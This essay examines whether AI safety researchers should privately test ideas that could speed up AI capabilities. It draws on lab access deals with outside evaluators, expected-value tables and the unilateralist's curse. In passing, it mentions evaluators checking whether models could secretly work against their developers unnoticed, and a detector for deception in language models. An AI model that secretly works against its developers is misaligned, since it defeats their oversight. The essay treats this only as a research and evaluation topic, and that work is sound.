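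Christiano found the objection about timing most compelling. He had developed RLHF partly as a step towards more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He expected these methods to start working on mid-sized versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. Instead, OpenAI had a better product before it had the safety research that RLHF was supposed to make possible.

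Christiano still thought the work was worthwhile. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems without first trying basic solutions. He also argued that holding back would have gained little, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then sped up more abruptly. The loss was small if his estimate of a few days is right, but if Oliver's is right, the research would have to be worth more than a month of everyone else's safety work.

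### What outsiders can see inside labs

By late 2026, two labs had begun letting outside evaluators examine some of their unpublished work. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the evaluator METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does, and to publish their conclusions about the risks.

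Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

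METR had been working on a separate study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under looser terms that let the company redact any information that wasn't already public. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

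Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

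McCandlish's reasoning resembles that of a safety researcher who keeps a successful test private. It supports the view that knowing what works is valuable even to well-funded competitors with plenty of ideas. The company also has a commercial reason to want the same secrecy, which weakens the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR put the true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

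OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
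- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Depending on what an assessment needs, the groups can see unreleased models, source code, training data and technical documents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

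Some safety researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and none could read OpenAI's internal chat. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

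### What a version for ideas would need

These arrangements are for assessing a lab's models, its safeguards and the speed of its research, not for testing outsiders' ideas. A researcher with a new training method can't send it to METR, Apollo or the others to find out whether Anthropic or OpenAI already uses it. METR's team at Anthropic might not know, because the terms exclude details of model architecture, an exclusion that would cover many of the ideas safety researchers worry about.

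Another problem with the existing rules is that redactions and approvals keep a lab's secrets from the public, while someone submitting an idea needs to keep it from most of the lab. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants, calls for secure infrastructure that allows thorough audits while protecting intellectual property, for example by preventing the theft of models. A system for submitting ideas would need to give outsiders similar protection.

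A modest version could answer only whether a lab already knows an idea. A few people with no role in training models would read the description, search the lab's internal records and reply only "known" or "not found". "Known" could cover methods the lab has rejected as well as those it uses, so the reply would reveal little about its secrets. The lab could formally confirm the reply, as OpenAI may do for Apollo's findings. The people who read the submissions would have to agree not to work on capability for some time afterwards, since they would remember the new ideas they had seen.

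An Effective Altruism Forum post proposed that one or more safety-focused labs give outsiders access to their private research in return for agreements about secrecy, publication and competing work. A researcher could then check whether an idea was new without describing it to anyone. But they would also see the lab's other secrets, which could be far more dangerous than the idea being checked. The post's author also worried about leaks and doubted that many people would join, because academics need to publish.

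Testing a new idea at full scale would require a much stronger agreement. Before the run, the researcher and the lab would have to settle who may see the result, whether the lab may use the method, and what happens to the code. An outside assessor would also need to inspect later training runs to check that the lab had kept to the agreement. OpenAI already lets assessors see source code when an evaluation needs it, so this isn't impossible. But an engineer who had seen the method work might later propose something similar, and an assessor would struggle to tell whether the engineer had copied it.

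A lab would also need a reason to take part. It might spend compute on Donald's alarm, because both sides would want to use the alarm if it worked. But it would have little reason to test a cheaper way to train models if it had to promise not to use the method.

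## When the answer is worth the risk

If no lab will test an idea on terms the researcher can accept, the researcher has to decide whether the answer is worth getting. The value of information is how much better a person can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a fact before making it. A rain forecast is valuable to someone who would otherwise leave their umbrella at home, but not to someone who always carries one.

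If Donald would keep the result of the ImageNet test private and continue the same research whatever the outcome, the test has no value as information. It would still use compute, and a successful result could leak, so Donald shouldn't run it.

The test would have value if its result could change what else Donald does. Donald might drop a planned year of work on the method if it fails the test, or approach a lab's safety team if it succeeds. Szilard's neutron experiment met this condition.

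### Three policies compared

Take a researcher who has written a paper on detecting deception in language models. The detector relies on an unusual way of training the model, which might also make training much cheaper. The researcher can withhold the paper, publish it without checking, or run a private test and publish only if the result is negative, meaning that training doesn't seem to get cheaper. All the numbers here are invented:

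- Publishing the paper does 1 unit of good, whether or not the training method saves compute.
- If the method would work at full scale, publishing the paper also does 30 units of harm.
- If the method works and a successful test of it leaks, the leak does 60 units of harm, because developers take a demonstrated result more seriously than an argument.
- The test costs 0.1 units, and a correct positive result has a 10% chance of leaking.
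- As in the earlier example, the method has a 5% chance of working, and the test detects 70% of methods that work but wrongly approves 10% of those that don't.

Withholding the paper scores 0. Publishing it untested scores 1 − (0.05 × 30), which is −0.5. Testing first takes more steps:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by publishing after a negative result | (0.05 × 0.30) + (0.95 × 0.90) | +0.87 |
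| Harm from publishing a working method that the test missed | 0.05 × 0.30 × 30 | −0.45 |
| Harm from a leaked success | 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 60 | −0.21 |
| Cost of the test | | −0.10 |
| Total | | 0.11 |

Testing scores best, but only by a small margin. Working methods that the test misses do more than twice as much harm as leaks, so a researcher who worries only about secrecy is neglecting the bigger danger. The score would rise to 0.34 if the test detected 90% of working methods, and fall to −0.35 if it detected only 30%, in which case the researcher would do better to withhold the paper without testing.

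Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the same weakness in tests of whole AI systems. They estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects, which is only a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate *r*, the probability that they understate the true level by at least *g* is *e*^(−*rg*). They therefore understate it by at least one unit 14% of the time when *r* is 2, and 61% of the time when *r* is 0.5. A researcher's small test that finds no benefit may similarly understate the true benefit of an idea.

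Someone who would withhold the paper even after a negative result never publishes, so they give up the 0.87 of good and avoid the 0.45 of harm. Only the cost of the test and the risk of a leak remain, for a score of −0.31.

With these numbers, publishing does more good than harm only if the chance that the method works is below 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. The researcher starts at 5%, so they would withhold the paper. A negative result lowers the chance to 1.7%, and the researcher publishes. But someone who started at 10% would still be at 3.6% after a negative result. The test would be pointless for them because they would withhold the paper either way.

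At a starting estimate of 1%, publishing untested scores 1 − (0.01 × 30), or 0.70. Testing first scores 0.894 − 0.09 − 0.042 − 0.1, or 0.66. The test prevents some harm, but it also uses resources, might leak, and sometimes leads the researcher to withhold a harmless paper. With the other numbers unchanged, testing beats both alternatives only if the researcher's starting estimate is between about 1.2% and 5.8%.

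The leak risk matters too. Without it, testing would score 0.32. If every correct positive result leaked, the harm would be 0.05 × 0.70 × 60, or 2.1. Testing therefore falls below withholding once the chance of a leak passes 0.32 ÷ 2.1, about 15%. If each person who knows the result keeps it secret with probability 95%, and their lapses are independent, that point lies between three people and four:

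| People who know, including the researcher | Chance of a leak | Score for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 19% | −0.07 |

These probabilities have to cover the whole period in which the result would matter.

### Inputs that nobody can measure

The researcher can measure how much money and time the test takes. They can also roughly estimate its accuracy by trying it on published methods that developers have already tried in large models, successfully or not. This is safe, but developers publish so few of their failures that the false-positive rate will be hard to estimate.

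Nobody can measure the other inputs. No one has counted how many safety researchers' ideas would work at full scale, and a count of leaks would leave out the ones that nobody noticed. The hardest input to estimate is how the harm compares with the benefit. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a post on the same dilemma, says that people unfortunately can't just measure advances in capability and alignment and compare them, and that most such decisions will probably rest on intuition.

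The intuition has to be quite precise. Suppose a leaked success always does twice as much harm as publishing the untested idea. Then the researcher should publish without testing if publishing a working idea does less than about 8 units of harm, and withhold the paper without testing if it does more than about 35. Testing is best only between those values, which differ by a factor of about four. Christiano and Oliver's estimates of ChatGPT's effect differed by about the same factor.

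So a calculation like this can't settle whether a researcher should test an ordinary idea. But it can rule out some tests that no plausible numbers would justify, such as one by someone who has already decided to stay silent.

### The unilateralist's curse

One piece of advice in *we summarized the top info hazard articles* is to estimate an action's expected value, adjust for the "unilateralist's curse" if several people could each take the same action, and go ahead if the result is positive.

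*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. All of them want what is best for everyone, and most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The discovery becomes public because the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable view of publishing.

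In the mathematical version, *N* people are considering an action whose true value is *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, and each acts if their own estimate is positive. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the action is harmful, *V*\* is negative, and a person correctly holds back when their error is smaller than −*V*\*. Everyone holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one person acts is

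*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1. One person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

If four researchers have the same capability idea and each privately decides whether to test it, they will test it too often, because the one who goes ahead will tend to be the one who most underestimates the danger. That person may also take the fewest precautions, because someone who thinks leaks are unlikely has little reason to work on an offline computer.

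One publication is enough to make information public, but one private test changes very little for anyone else unless the result leaks. The harm from private tests builds up gradually, as more people run them. If five people test a working idea, each with a 70% chance of getting a positive result and a 10% chance of then leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, though each person might have counted only their own 7%.

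The curse applies more directly to what people do after a success, because anyone who knows the result can reveal it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that fission released more neutrons than it used up. He sincerely vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. The paper credits him with triggering Britain's bomb project, which seems too strong, since George Thomson had decided that spring to warn the government. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

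The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block an action. At Conjecture, every member of a secret project had to agree before the company could make it less secret. This kind of rule stops the most optimistic person from releasing a result alone, but it also lets the most pessimistic person block the release. If the true value of releasing a result is +1, and four people each judge it with the same errors as before, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them will block it.

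### Correcting for other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias, and suggest several ways to do so.

People can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often works for surprise parties and international treaties, but it works poorly for secret ideas. The paper acknowledges that sharing information may itself be the action in dispute, and that the people involved may not know who the others are.

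Researchers can use a second approach without communicating with each other. The winner of an auction is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, a researcher can ask what the test would be worth if everyone else who had the idea had decided against testing it. In one example, the true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. One person alone should go ahead if their estimate is above 0, but with two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

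Smaller errors would lower these thresholds in proportion. Testing scored 0.11 in the earlier example. If two people could run the test, that score is high enough only when the standard deviations are below about 0.2. But raising the harm from 30 to 40 units, and the harm from a leaked success to match, would lower the score by 0.22 on its own. A researcher who gets a small positive score should therefore not run the test if they think even one other person might have the same idea.

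People can also agree to defer to a group, even if they privately disagree with it. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Unlike the uranium physicists, the biologists refrained from doing the experiments. Researchers with capability ideas have no comparable group to defer to.

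They can still imagine a vote. Another of the paper's rules is to act only if you think most of the people able to take the action would vote for it. This takes no communication, so it suits someone with a secret. But people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It's also hard to decide who gets a vote. Some people can't take the action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never learned how. If Donald imagines a vote among people who can train neural networks, he will leave out many of those most worried about AI.

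### How far the curse applies

The unilateralist's curse depends on people acting naively on their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what happens if they don't. It considers 15 people deciding whether to write a risky paper, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly whether the paper would do good. If the paper would be harmful and each person follows their own judgement, there is about a 99% chance that someone will write it.

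If each person allows for what the others' silence would mean, the best strategy for each is partly random. Someone who thinks the paper would be good should write it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then gets written about 43% of the time, and a good one goes unwritten about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Careful reasoning alone therefore helps a lot, but consulting each other helps far more. According to the post, Bostrom and colleagues already knew most of this, and its criticism is aimed at people who cite the curse as if it applied to everyone.

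Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that society often has other ways of catching mistakes. A chemist whose software finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI combines all three.

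His drug example also shows that AI research lacks a comparable test for danger. Drug trials stop dangerous drugs, but an AI lab's tests mostly stop methods that don't work, so a method that works, which is what the safety researcher fears, will pass.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has done far more good than harm, citing examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse helped to offset this. The post itself makes an exception for fields that need particular caution, such as weapons technology, though it says well-meaning people acting alone matter little there. Safety researchers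 disagree about whether a cheaper way to train AI is more like handwashing or more like weapons technology.

A commenter on that post suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A private test involves both thinking and acting, because someone who runs it to form their own opinion also creates a result that other people could use.

The unilateralist's curse is probably weakest for unusual ideas, where one researcher's decision to run a test matters most. Dozens of people may have thought of a common idea, and the most optimistic of them will probably test it whatever the others do, so one more private test adds little. But an unusual idea from alignment theory may have occurred to only one researcher, who then has nobody else's judgement to allow for.

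*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AGI, uses the curse's name for a different effect. In the model, if a developer trusts its own safety measures more than a rival's, it has more reason to go first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. A safety researcher might likewise feel it is better to test an idea before a lab does. But a developer that wins the race shuts out its rival, whereas a private test doesn't stop a lab from running the same experiment.

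### Cheaper ways to get an answer

A literature search should come before the experiment. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis recommends asking two things about a piece of information: how big its effect could be, and how many people already know it or soon will. A search helps answer the second question. If 40 of every 100 such ideas have already been published with results, the researcher can publish those 40 with little added harm, and the search is worth about 0.4 units on the earlier scale, nearly four times as much as going straight to the test. An earlier paper that proposes the idea without testing it is much less reassuring.

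The researcher in the example may also not need to know whether the unusual training method saves compute. They could test whether the deception detector works on a model trained in the ordinary way. If it keeps even a fifth of its usefulness, publishing that version scores 0.2 with no risk from the unusual method, compared with 0.11 for testing the method.

Donald could similarly use a small set of images and measure only how often the alarm spots unfamiliar pictures, without checking whether it makes the classifier a better product. A test limited to the safety question produces less that a lab could use. Narrowing the test this way is hard if the training program prints the loss at every step, and it won't help a researcher whose only question is whether a method makes training cheaper. The Convergence Analysis post also warns anyone who publishes only part of an idea to check whether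 readers could work out the rest.

One trusted adviser can catch mistakes that a search can't. A commenter on the same post quoted Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who advised anyone with a possibly dangerous idea to ask three trusted people to think about the consequences, then gradually ask more people. He thought even a 1% chance of catastrophe was enough reason to ask, because if 100 people each take that chance, somebody will probably cause one. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

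But three advisers and the researcher make four people, one too many according to the earlier table. The researcher can reduce the risk by consulting the advisers before the test, when there is no result to leak, and telling at most one of them the result. Telling one adviser lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.12, but their advice makes up for this if it raises the share of working methods the test detects from 70% to 79%.

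A good adviser may already know the idea or be close to finding it, and could reasonably refuse to hear a secret that might restrict their own work. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* proposes that people who hear a dangerous idea in confidence should keep quiet unless they already knew it or later discover it through their own research. Someone who would have found it within a week would stay silent only for that week. This rule makes it easier to agree to listen, but Kwa's team at MIRI found that people often can't tell which part of a thought was their own.

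Before testing an idea, the researcher can write down how likely it is to work and what they will do if it succeeds or fails. If they would do the same thing either way, they can skip the test. Writing this down takes almost no effort, and notes kept on paper can't leak online.

A record of past ideas makes the prediction more reliable. Suppose a researcher has tested 60 similar ideas, and all of them failed. That would happen 55% of the time if 1% of the researcher's ideas worked, but only 5% of the time if 5% did. The record is strong evidence that the success rate is nearer 1%, and at 1% publishing without a test was the better choice in the earlier calculation. The record provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of ideas.

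If the researcher still wants to run the test, they should set a stopping rule beforehand that limits how many versions they try. A researcher who tries five versions of a useless idea, each with an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, has a 41% chance of seeing at least one pass.

The rule should also treat successes and failures differently. In the example, the chance that the method works is 27% after a first success. Even if a second test with independent errors failed, the chance would be 11%, well above 3.3%, so the researcher would withhold the paper whatever the second test showed. But that test could produce the evidence that convinces a lab. After a first success, the researcher should therefore stop testing and at most reread the code for bugs.

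After a failed test, the researchers are about to publish, so a second test on a larger model may be worthwhile. If the second test is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors and also costs 0.1 units, the whole policy's score rises from 0.11 to 0.18. But larger models cost more to train, and the second test is worth adding only if it costs less than about 0.18 units.
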